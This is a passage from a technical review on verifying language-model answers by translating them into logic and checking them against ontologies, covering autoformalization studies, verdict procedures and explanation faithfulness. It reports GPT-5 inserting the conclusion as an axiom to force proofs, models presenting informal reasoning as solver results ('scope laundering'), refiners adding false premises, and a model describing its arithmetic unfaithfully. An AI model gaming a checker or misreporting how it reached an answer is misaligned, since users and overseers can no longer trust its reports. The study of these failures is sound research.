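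The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When they could choose their own answer, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" verdicts were correct. Kim and colleagues then had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge 124 wrong answers from the single-pass runs, and it considered the translation accurate in 95 of them. It judged the translation inaccurate in 35% of the errors with the hint and 16% without it, so the hint may have had some effect, but these percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases. The researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming in this version, but they acknowledge that their checks may have missed inaccurate translations.

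The two-stage version was meant to separate translation from proof. The model first wrote the axioms and the conclusion. It then received them again, with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. Between 82% and 95% of these final outputs compiled. Across three runs totaling 909 attempts, GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 cases. The researchers set aside two cases from faulty problems and classified the other 105. In 59 of them, GPT-5 had added the conclusion as an axiom. In 17, it had added common knowledge that was missing from the premises, and in 13, something with no basis. Another 12 additions created a contradiction. GPT-5 seems to have done this mainly when honest attempts failed, because on problems where it fabricated an axiom in some runs but not others, the runs with fabrication took more attempts.

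DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at this point. Its errors came earlier, in the translation. In one problem about the Olympics, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer games. GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place and the conclusion as a statement about an event. It could not connect the two, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, but still reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula, which made the proof trivial, and reported "true". This was the expected answer, and the judge did not detect that the premise had changed.

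A program can detect GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. A checker with a fixed ontology can prevent them by loading the axioms from a file the language model cannot edit. Neither measure helps with DeepSeek-R1's error. Linking "pneumonia" to BP is the same mistake, because it changes what the claim is about to make it match an axiom.

Using another language model to judge the translation helps only partly. In one FOLIO problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge missed the error. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found six missed errors, along with false alarms about formulas logically equivalent to the correct one. Repeated runs can reveal some problems that a judge overlooks. For example, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about at least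 one person in one run and about everyone in another.

### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Puzzles in a logic dataset are meant to contain everything needed to solve them, but ordinary answers leave a lot unsaid, so a translator has to decide how much of it to add. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Know Your Limits* using ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage with a statement and is labelled by whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral").

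The original labels reflect how people would normally interpret a contract. Wang and colleagues replaced them with strict logical ones. For instance, one contract allows the recipient to use information solely for the purpose the other party disclosed it for. This does not entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state that purpose.

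The re-annotation changed 71 labels from entailed to neutral, 18 from contradicted to neutral, and 20 in other ways. The paper reports 400 re-annotated examples, but its label totals add up to 500, so the 71 changes are either 18% or 14% of the examples. The researchers also wrote new variants of some statements, which brought the set used for testing to 610.

The strict labels are not always obvious either. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral. One contract covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Wang and colleagues label the statement that this includes spoken information as neutral, though many readers would say that it obviously does.

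They then compared several ways to classify the examples with five language models. The table gives the accuracy when the model answered directly, when it translated the text into formulas and worked out the label itself, and when a solver worked out the label from the formulas. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 48% of the time. The last column is the share of solver programs that remained unusable after up to three rounds of repair.

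| Model | Direct answer | Model with formulas | Solver with formulas | Unusable programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy, but accuracy improved for only three of the five models, and the improvement was large only for Claude. The solver did worse than the model in every row, partly because many programs did not work and partly because the solver can't use unstated premises. It returns "neutral" whenever the translation leaves out a necessary assumption.

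The models' higher scores came partly from answers that their formulas did not support. Wang and colleagues instructed the models to run the solver on their formulas and report the result, but the models often reported that a statement was entailed or contradicted when the solver, run on the same formulas, returned "neutral". The models had reasoned informally and presented the result as a formal one, which the researchers call "scope laundering". It occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding invalid inputs.

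Some of the laundered labels may well have been correct, but the derivation that appears to support them does not exist. This is easy to prevent if the checker runs the solver itself and displays only what the solver returned.

Missing assumptions are harder to deal with. Wang and colleagues told the models to write down any assumptions that a contract's context required, and the models sometimes invented them. One contract said that either party must return all materials on request. When asked whether the recipient could keep some information afterwards, a model added axioms about permissions and about obligations that outlast the agreement, none of which were in the text. The researchers suggest that future work leave such gaps open and have the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, which a lawyer could then accept or reject. This would also suit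 an ontology. If a model calls bacterial pneumonia contagious, the checker could report that this would follow if every infectious disease were contagious, an assumption most doctors would immediately reject.

### Sampling several translations

Software can easily detect a formula that breaks the rules of the logic and send the error message back to the model for repair. But a formula that runs may still be wrong. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's programs for a set of law school admission questions ran 88% of the time without repair and 98% with up to three rounds of repair. Accuracy rose from 36% to 46% after two rounds, then fell to 37% after three.

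Their own method generates many translations and discards the suspicious ones:

1. The model drafts up to 20 plans in English, each of which lists the things in the problem, their possible values and the constraints on them.
2. It writes a solver program for each plan and repairs the ones that do not run.
3. The solver tests every answer option. If a program allows no option or more than one, the method discards it.
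4. The remaining programs vote on the answer.

With GPT-4, discarding these programs raised accuracy on the admission questions from 45.1% to 78.4%. Without this step, accuracy levelled off at around 45% as more samples were drawn. Discarding programs made almost no difference on three easier datasets, where accuracy was already at least 98%. Newer models also have less to gain. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% when it reasoned only in English and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune.

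The discarding step works because an exam question has exactly one right option, so a program that allows two must contain a mistake. It would not work for claims in a model's answer, because "unknown" is often the correct result under the open-world assumption. A checker that discarded every translation with that result would lose all three accurate translations of the pneumonia sentence and keep the three inaccurate ones.

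Drafting several translations is still useful because disagreement between them is a warning sign. Agreement is weaker evidence, since about one in seven of the answers from GPT-4's programs was wrong even after the discarding and the vote. Ni and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee the correct meaning.

### Comparing two independent translations

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It translates this reasoning into logic in two different ways and looks for disagreement between the translations. When a step fails the logical check, the fault may lie in the reasoning or in the translation, and the system tries to determine which.

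One system translates each step of a model's answer directly into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. It also rewrites the step in stricter English, with hidden assumptions made explicit, and translates that version too. A component called the Self-Auditor compares the facts, constraints and conclusions in the two programs. If the programs differ substantially, or if the failure disappears after a small change that the text permits, the system attributes the failure to the translation.

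This could help with the pneumonia sentence. A stricter version might read "Every case of pneumonia, whatever its cause, is an infectious disease", which is much harder to confuse with a claim about bacterial pneumonia. But the same language model produces both translations, so both may contain the same mistake, particularly if BP is the only class available.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the system could separate sound reasoning from reasoning with a definite flaw, using 240 manually checked examples from mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. It did better than all the alternatives they tried, with an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100. The F1 score falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Removing the Self-Auditor lowered the score substantially.

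Over three rounds of feedback from the Self-Auditor, translation errors, counted here as failures of Prolog syntax, fell from 20.1% to nearly zero, and the share of examples that passed rose from 53.4% to 81.4%. The system learned to write working programs, but these figures do not measure how often a working program had the wrong meaning.

### Translating there and back

A round-trip check translates a sentence into logic, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. If the two formulas are not equivalent, at least one of the three translations has changed the meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When the formulas differed, a language model tried to identify the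 faulty translation, and the system repaired it and repeated the steps after it.

The formulas matched for 45–67% of the rules before any repair, depending on the model and the type of law, and for 79–86% after repair. GPT-5.2 was poor at locating errors and attributed them to the initial translation most of the time. When Claude located the errors and GPT-5.2 still translated, the formulas matched for 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules. The repairs aim to make the formulas agree and could succeed without making either of them right, so these percentages do not measure accuracy.

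To test whether agreement indicated preserved meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate, much smaller language model compare each original rule with the English version produced from its formula. Rules that failed the round trip had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. The check is therefore somewhat informative, but about 16% of the rules that passed had still drifted by this rather noisy measure.

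The round trip misses any error that survives all three translations. Suppose the checker has turned "Only bacteria cause pneumonia" into BP ⊑ ∃causedBy.Bacterium. An accurate translation back into English gives "Every case of bacterial pneumonia has at least one bacterium as a cause", and an accurate translation of that gives the same formula again. The formulas match even though the first one mistranslates the original sentence. The check does better when a missing term leads to different substitutes, because the formulas then differ. This pattern recurred among the 26 rules that no repair method could fix, and the mismatch at least showed that something was wrong.

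The user can compare the tested statement with the original sentence, which the round trip does not do. A checker could print the statement it tested, in fixed sentence patterns, next to the model's own words. Someone who reads "Only bacteria cause pneumonia" beside "Checked: every case of bacterial pneumonia has at least one bacterium as a cause" has a fair chance of noticing that the claims differ.

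## Checking an answer against an ontology and explaining the verdict

Once a claim is in logical form, a reasoner can check whether the ontology entails it, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined.

### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose the checker has an ontology and one translated claim of the form A ⊑ C, "every A is a C". It can reach a verdict as follows:

1. Ask the reasoner whether the ontology is consistent and which of its classes are unsatisfiable. If the ontology is inconsistent or A is unsatisfiable, stop and report the fault.
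2. Ask whether the ontology entails the claim. If it does, the verdict is "entailed".
3. If not, add the claim to a copy of the ontology and repeat the first check. If the copy is inconsistent, or if some class that could have members before no longer can, the verdict is "contradicted".
4. If neither happens, the verdict is "undetermined".
5. For the first two verdicts, find a justification and put it into sentences.

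The first step is necessary because every claim about an unsatisfiable class is trivially true. In the early version of DICE, the intensive-care terminology, nothing could be a brain, so a checker without this step would have confirmed that every brain is a kidney. The step also ensures that no claim gets two verdicts. Adding a claim that the ontology already entails changes nothing, so any class that could have members before still can.

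The pneumonia ontology passes the first step. The table shows what happens to three claims after that.

| Claim | Does the ontology entail it? | Does adding it empty a class? | Verdict | Is the ontology still consistent with the claim added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease. | Yes | No | Entailed | Yes |
| Bacterial pneumonia is a genetic disease. | No | Yes, BP | Contradicted | Yes |
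| Bacterial pneumonia is contagious. | No | No | Undetermined | Yes |

The last column is the same for all three claims, so a checker that tests only for consistency would accept them all. It would reject the second claim only if the ontology also contained a patient with bacterial pneumonia, and an ontology of diseases usually contains no patients. Developers who want to rely on a consistency test can avoid this problem by first adding an invented member to every class.

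The third step looks at every class because a wrong claim can empty a class other than the one it is about. If a model writes that every lung disease is genetic, adding LungDisease ⊑ GeneticDisease does not empty the class of lung diseases, because some of them could be genetic and not infectious. But bacterial pneumonia (BP) is also a lung disease, so the claim would make it genetic, and BP could no longer have members.

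This assumes that every class has real members, which is not always true. An ontology of historical medicine might include a class of diseases caused by an imbalance of the humours, and a claim implying that the class has no members may well be true. Developers would have to exempt such classes.

When an answer contains several claims, the checker should test them together as well as separately. The pneumonia ontology contains nothing about asthma, so "asthma is an infectious disease" and "asthma is a genetic disease" are each undetermined on their own, but together they conflict with a6, the axiom that nothing is both.

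A reasoner may also run out of time. A checker should report a timeout separately from "undetermined", which means that the reasoner finished both tests and neither succeeded. Description logics make this distinction practical because reasoning in most of them always terminates. In first-order logic, a failed search for a proof may only mean that the program stopped too early.

### What the checker can explain

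When the ontology entails a claim, the checker explains the verdict with a clause beginning with "because". For the first claim in the table, it can build this clause from J2, the justification that goes through bacterial infections, and mention that a second justification exists.

When a claim is contradicted, the justification for the emptied class consists of the claim and the axioms that refute it. For the claim about lung diseases, the refutation is a counterexample: "Not every lung disease is a genetic disease, because bacterial pneumonia is a lung disease and an infectious disease, and nothing is both an infectious disease and a genetic disease." A refutation often doesn't provide the right answer. For example, someone who learns that a disease is not genetic still doesn't know what causes it.

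An undetermined claim has no justification, so the checker should not print a because-clause at all. It would be easy to print the most closely related axioms instead, but readers would take them for reasons. The checker can still give the user some useful information:

- It can describe two situations that fit all the axioms, one in which bacterial pneumonia is contagious and one in which it is not.
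- It can name an extra assumption that would settle the question.
- It can list what the ontology does entail about bacterial pneumonia.

"The ontology does not settle this" is more accurate than "The ontology does not support this claim", which sounds like criticism even though the claim may be true.

"Undetermined" is also the only verdict that new axioms should change. Inference in OWL is monotonic, so adding axioms cannot undo an entailment or a contradiction, though it can introduce a fault that the first step will then find. Deleting an axiom, or correcting one without adding anything, can change only the other two verdicts, while a correction that adds something can change any of the three.

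### A prototype for engine failures

Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, built a small checker of this kind. Its ontology covers two types of engine, "oil" and electric, and four components: batteries, motors, pistons and spark plugs. One relation, CausesFailure, connects components to engines. The program works in a loop:

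1. The language model answers a question.
2. A classifier turns the answer into a logical statement, such as Battery_1 CausesFailure OilEngine_1.
3. The program adds the statement to the ontology, and the OWL reasoner HermiT checks whether the result is consistent.
4. If it is, the program accepts the answer. If not, it writes a new prompt that describes the conflict and asks the model to revise its answer.

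The classifier uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method. To train it, Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti listed every statement, true or false, that the ontology's vocabulary allows about engine failure, and generated several English versions of each. This method of translating a narrow range of sentences is transparent and takes little compute. But such a classifier always chooses from its list, so it would turn "The battery is heavy" into a claim about engine failure unless the developers add an option for "none of these".

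Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti evaluated the system on four statements and simulated the model's revised answers by hand. This shows that the parts can run together, but it isn't evidence for the significant improvements in accuracy mentioned in the abstract, because no language model responded to the feedback.

The prototype also has a logical problem because it counts an answer as validated if it is consistent with the ontology. By this rule, all three claims about bacterial pneumonia would pass. So would the claim that a spark plug makes an electric engine fail, because none of the axioms in the paper rule it out, even though electric engines have no spark plugs. The feedback loop could make this worse, because the model can remove a conflict by switching to a claim that the ontology does not cover, and the program will accept the new claim even if it is false.

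The axioms in the paper do not seem to produce the reported results either. Two of them are about failures:

- Piston ⊑ ∃CausesFailure.OilEngine
- Battery ⊑ ∃CausesFailure.ElectricEngine

Another axiom makes oil engines and electric engines disjoint, meaning that no engine is both. The table compares the paper's results with what follows from these axioms.

| Statement | Result in the paper | Result from the listed axioms |
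|---|---|---|
| The battery causes the oil engine to fail. | Inconsistent | Undetermined |
| The piston causes the oil engine to fail. | Consistent | Undetermined |
| The motor causes the electric engine to fail. | Consistent | Undetermined |
| The battery does not cause the electric engine to fail. | Inconsistent | Undetermined |

The second axiom about failures means that every battery causes at least one electric engine to fail. The same battery could also cause an oil engine to fail, so the first statement is consistent. To rule it out, the ontology would need the axiom Battery ⊑ ∀CausesFailure.ElectricEngine, which means that batteries cause only electric engines to fail. The oil engine would then also have to be an electric engine, which the disjointness axiom forbids.

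The fourth statement is also consistent, because the battery may cause a different electric engine to fail. Likewise, the piston has to cause some oil engine to fail, but not necessarily this one. No listed axiom concerns failures caused by motors. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti give their axioms as examples, so the program may contain others that explain the results. If so, a user would need to see those axioms in an explanation.

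The axioms also describe engines oddly. They were probably meant to express that a battery *can* make an electric engine fail, but as written, they mean that every battery does. A reasoner would infer that even a new, unused battery has caused an engine to fail.

### Changing the premises until the answer follows

In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) used a prover to test human-written explanations. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, has no fixed ontology. Each problem consists of a premise, a conclusion and an explanation that should connect them. In one example, the premise is that a woman is playing the violin, the conclusion is that she is playing an instrument, and the explanation is that a violin is an instrument.

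A language model translates the three parts into logic, using the explanation as axioms, and drafts a proof. Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, then tests the draft. If a step fails, the language model receives that step and rewrites the explanation. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

With GPT-4, the share of logically valid explanations rose substantially on all three datasets:

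- from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, which has everyday descriptions and one explanatory sentence per problem
- from 12% to 55% on QASC, which has science questions and usually two sentences
- from 2% to 37% on WorldTree, which has science questions and up to 16 sentences

The same researchers improved the system in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025). The new version, Faithful-Refiner, parses each sentence before translating it and gives the model more detailed feedback. With DeepSeek-V3, Faithful-Refiner reached 95%, 90% and 73% on the three datasets, while the original system reached 69%, 38% and 31%.

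Faithful-Refiner also tests whether the axioms contradict each other by replacing the conclusion with "False" and trying to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the system prompts the model to repair the axioms. This test serves the same purpose as the first step of the ontology checker.

*Decompose-and-Formalise* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) first arranges the argument as a tree of intermediate conclusions. It then checks the tree from the bottom up and rewrites only the step that failed. On EntailmentBank, another dataset of science explanations, it produced valid explanations for 69–79% of the problems, depending on the model, compared with 44–52% for Faithful-Refiner.

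These improvements are large, but they are in how often the system can complete a proof, and it is allowed to change the premises to do so. An example in the 2026 paper shows how this can go wrong. The premises are that Rosa is the daughter of a building contractor and that building contractors oversee construction sites. The system has to prove that Rosa's father or mother is responsible for overseeing traffic. It makes the argument valid by adding a false premise, that anyone who oversees a construction site also oversees traffic.

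Given the claim that bacterial pneumonia is contagious, such a system could add "every infectious disease is contagious" and report success. A checker with a fixed ontology cannot add statements, so it needs the verdict "undetermined". When Quan and colleagues tested their 2026 system's repairs on ProofWriter, a dataset of artificial logic problems, they left out the problems whose correct answer was "unknown". Those problems have no proof to complete, but leaving them out means the test does not show whether the system would invent one.

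People who checked the 2024 system's explanations found few false sentences. In QASC, they found errors in 1.82% of the explanations that GPT-4 had refined and 2.27% of those that GPT-3.5 had refined, which is one explanation in each case given the sample size. They found none in the other two datasets. However, people had written the original explanations, and the datasets already marked the conclusions as correct. The error rate would be much higher if the system had to support wrong conclusions, because each would need at least one false premise.

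An experiment with Faithful-Refiner also shows that completed proofs are a poor measure of accuracy. The system normally asks a language model to look for quantifier errors, such as an axiom that all animals are mammals. When Quan and colleagues removed this check for DeepSeek-V3 on QASC, the share of completed proofs rose from 90% to 93%, but quantifier errors also rose, by 10 percentage points.

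One possible remedy is to score the added premises for plausibility. *PEIRCE* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), a software framework from several of the same researchers, combines the proof check with three such scores, which measure how many new concepts an explanation introduces, how strongly a language model judges its steps to support each other, and how much it relies on words like "might". In one example, a cat chases a bird. The explanation that the bird flew away scored 0.25 for the strength of its steps, and the explanation that it caught a worm scored 0.09. Scores like these might flag the premise about traffic, but they would be less useful against false statements that sound right.

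### How often a reasoner can refute a wrong answer

An ontology can refute a false claim only if its axioms rule that claim out. Vaidya and colleagues created multiple-choice questions that give some idea of how often this happens. They made the wrong options by changing one element at a time in correct descriptions from three ontologies. They then used HermiT to test whether the ontology entailed or contradicted each option.

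Their example about grain boundaries shows the main possibilities. The correct description has exactly two crystals:

- "Exactly one crystal" contradicts the ontology, because nothing can have exactly one and exactly two.
- "Exactly two alloy crystals" is undetermined. The ontology does not require the crystals to be alloys, but does not forbid it.
- "At least one crystal" follows from the ontology. Vaidya and colleagues call this a weakening, and count it as wrong because the question asks for the *best* description.

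The table shows how the wrong options in the finished questions were distributed. The entailed ones are almost all weakenings.

| | Pizza | Materials science | Human diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 85 | 1,071 | 9,969 |
| Disjointness declarations | 77 | 15 | 26 |
| Contradicted options | 43.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Undetermined options | 20.2% | 61.4% | 45.7% |
| Entailed options | 36.3% | 37.5% | 52.4% |

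Leaving out the entailed options, which are true according to the ontology, a reasoner can refute about 68% of the rest for pizzas, 4% for diseases and 2% for materials science. The pizza ontology, a teaching example, has nearly as many disjointness declarations as classes. The disease ontology has one such declaration for every 383 classes.

The figures for the two scientific ontologies may even be too favourable. Vaidya and colleagues gave contradictions priority when they chose three wrong options for each question, so the low percentages mean that there were hardly any contradictions to choose. However, their test counts an option as a contradiction only if no member of the class could fit it, so it would miss the claim that every lung disease is genetic. Also, a program made these options by slightly changing correct descriptions, whereas language models may make cruder mistakes that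 are easier to refute.

Vaidya and colleagues gave the questions to six language models without showing them the ontologies. Accuracy ranged from 41.1% to 76.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, scored between 74.9% and 76.8% on each of the three ontologies. Newer models would probably do better, but the scores are hard to interpret because a model that chooses "at least one crystal" has chosen a true statement, and when a model disagrees with an ontology, the ontology may be wrong.

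Judging by the scores and the table, a reasoner would catch few wrong answers. If models choose among the wrong options in proportion to how common those options are, then out of 1,000 wrong choices about diseases, a reasoner would refute 19, leave 457 undetermined and confirm 524. It would confirm those 524 because they follow from the ontology, even though they are not the best description.

Some ontologies have this problem because of the logic they are written in. EL and EL+ cannot express disjointness, so an ontology written in them can never contradict a claim in the same logic. The version of SNOMED CT that Baader and Suntisrivaraporn debugged was in EL+, so a checker using it can confirm true answers but cannot reject most false ones. It could refute a denial, such as "bacterial pneumonia is not an infectious disease", if the ontology entailed the opposite, but it could not refute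 "bacterial pneumonia is a genetic disease".

Adding disjointness axioms is probably the most effective way to make an ontology better at catching false answers, and OWL lets developers declare a whole list of classes disjoint at once. But adding them is risky because medical categories often overlap. Even a6 is questionable. Inherited forms of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, result from a mutation, yet infected tissue can transmit them. If a model correctly described them as both genetic and infectious, the checker would refute the answer.

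### Errors, gaps and exceptions

A false axiom can reverse a verdict. With the faulty SNOMED CT definitions, a checker would confirm that amputating a finger is amputating a hand, and would refute a model's correct denial. Users can catch the error only by noticing the false axiom in the justification, but many consult the system because they lack the medical knowledge to recognize it.

Missing axioms usually do less harm, because the verdict is then "undetermined" and the user knows that the question is open. But if most verdicts are undetermined, people will stop reading them. Developers can reduce the number of undetermined verdicts by declaring that a list is complete, as the axiom with "only" would do for batteries and electric engines. The reasoner can then refute answers it would otherwise have left undetermined, so such an axiom is safe only if the list is complete. For example, if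 an ontology allowed only bacteria and viruses as causes of pneumonia, the reasoner would refute a correct answer about fungal pneumonia.

Exceptions are harder to deal with. One of the errors in the 2024 study of Explanation-Refiner was the sentence that all tetrapods have four limbs. Tetrapods include amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, so the sentence is wrong about snakes. In OWL, adding the axiom that snakes have no limbs makes "Snake" an unsatisfiable class instead of creating an exception, because a snake would need to have both four limbs and none. If the developers leave that axiom out, the checker will refute a model's correct statement that snakes have no limbs. They have to rewrite the general axiom to exclude snakes and every other exception.

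Some other logics handle exceptions better. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) adapts Faithful-Refiner to work with several logics, including some designed for reasoning about duties. In one example, a patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Respect for autonomy would normally be a reason not to treat them, but a high fever has left them severely confused, so the refusal is not an autonomous decision. The reason to treat them therefore prevails.

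They tested the logics on 103 problems, many of them from medical ethics. GPT-4o did best with KD, a fairly simple logic of obligation and permission, and produced a valid explanation for 77.67% of the problems. First-order logic did worse overall but best on common-sense problems. The logics for duties that apply only in certain circumstances led to more malformed formulas, especially in problems about what is normally the case. A more suitable logic therefore helps little if the language model cannot reliably write formulas in it.

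Allowing exceptions would also complicate the explanations. In a logic with rules about what is normally true, a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Inference is then no longer monotonic, and the deletion algorithm for finding justifications becomes unreliable. A few axioms may support a conclusion on their own but not when combined with the rest of the ontology. A good explanation would therefore also have to mention the absence of exceptions: "A frog has four limbs because it is a tetrapod, tetrapods normally have four limbs, and the ontology contains no exception for frogs."

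## Whether the explanation describes the model's computation

If a checker translates an answer accurately, the axioms are true and the final sentence is clear, then the because-clause gives a good reason to believe the answer. But the derivation provides no evidence about whether the language model reached its answer for that reason.

### Same answer, same explanation

The argument has four steps:

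1. The reasoner works from the translated answer and the ontology. It has no access to the model's computation.
2. It applies fixed rules, so the same answer and the same ontology always yield the same justifications.
3. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons.
4. Both models then get the same explanation, which cannot be a correct account of both.

Suppose model A connects bacterial pneumonia with bacterial infections, and those with infectious diseases, while model B answers yes to every question containing the word "bacterial". Both answer yes when asked whether bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease. For both, the checker can print the clause from J2, the justification that goes through bacterial infections. The clause fits model A but not model B, and someone who sees only the answer and the clause cannot tell which model produced the answer. The checker could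 also print J1, which goes through bacteria and pathogens, because its choice of justification does not depend on the model.

Probabilities make the point more exact. Let H be the hypothesis that the model took the route in J2, A the fact that it answered yes, and D the derivation that the reasoner returned. With a fixed ontology, the reasoner returns D whether or not H is true:

P(D | H, A) = P(D | not H, A) = 1

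It follows that P(H | D, A) = P(H | A), so someone who thought H was 60% likely after hearing the answer should still think so after reading the derivation.

The clause may still be right about the model, because a model trained on a lot of medical text may well connect pneumonia with infection roughly as J2 does. But we would infer this from what we know about the model's training. The derivation only supplies a hypothesis that someone could test.

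A checker might get around the first step by also reading the model's written reasons and choosing the justification that matches them. This helps only if those reasons are faithful, and even valid reasons may not be. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One process estimated that the sum was near 92, while a parallel process worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A proof checker would accept that account because every step is correct arithmetic, but the model computed the sum differently.

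### When a valid justification is enough

A derivation can be useful even if it doesn't describe the model's computation. A nurse who asks whether bacterial pneumonia is infectious wants to know about the disease. If the derivation is valid and the axioms are true, the answer is right, however the model found it. Mathematicians likewise accept proofs without asking how the author thought of them. Wick and Thompson could have defended their reconstructed explanations in the same way.

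The reply works whenever the checker can confirm the answer and the user can judge the axioms. It does not help with answers that the ontology leaves undetermined, which may be most of them. For those answers, the user has only the model to rely on, and whether to trust it depends partly on how it works.

An explanation that does not describe the model's computation also does not help people who have to make decisions about the model itself. Sun points out that users in high-stakes settings care about how a model derives an answer because they have to decide whether and how to rely on it, and that unfaithful explanations can hide how it fails. Even without faithful explanations, a hospital could usefully check a sample of answers against an ontology to learn how often the model is right on similar questions. But models A and B might do equally well on that sample and differ only on a new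 kind of question, such as whether lipoid pneumonia, a non-bacterial disease, is infectious. Model B wrongly answers yes because the question contains "bacterial".

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar question. The test runs as follows:

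1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a second case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another language model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the second question. It does this once with the explanation and once without. Both times, it sees the first question and the first answer.
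4. The first model answers the second question, which shows whether the guesses were right.

Their measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0% that they left accuracy unchanged, and a negative score that they made predictions worse.

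Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results of five predictors. All 18 models had a positive NSG overall, from 11.0% to 36.5%, but the results varied widely by subject. The NSG was 42.8% for questions about diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where several models had a negative NSG. Gemma 3 12B's was −30.4%, which means the predictors guessed its moral choices more accurately without its explanations.

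Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 let the car continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again killing the men.

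Each of these explanations came from the model that gave the answer. To test whether this mattered, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Model's own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
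| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations improved prediction more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that other models lack. But the table also shows that the other models' explanations gave between 88% and 95% of the same benefit, so most of what makes an explanation useful for prediction apparently does not require access to the model being explained.

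Part of the benefit may not come from the reasons the explanations give. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often the model would change its answer. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18.2% with the explanation. An explanation could reduce these errors just by making the first answer look well founded.

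Mayne and colleagues did not test explanations derived from an ontology, but the comparison in the table suggests how such explanations might perform. Like the outside model, a reasoner works from the answer and general knowledge of the subject. I expect its clauses would help somewhat with prediction, but they would lack whatever information a model has about itself. They might also be less useful than another language model's explanations, because language models learn from similar text and probably share some tendencies.

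Models A and B get the same because-clause when they give the same answer, so a predictor that relies on the clause will make the same guess about both. The clause therefore can't help predict both models on a question where they disagree. For example, after reading that bacterial infections are infectious diseases, the predictor will probably guess that the model does not call lipoid pneumonia infectious, which is right for A but wrong for B.

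The NSG of because-clauses would be easy to measure, since the test needs only the model's answers, but the result would be hard to interpret. If a model always answers medical questions correctly, a medical textbook predicts its answers perfectly, however the model computes them. A high score could therefore mean only that the model and the ontology are both accurate. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, but the ontology contains no derivation that supports them.

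### Answers that come before the reasons

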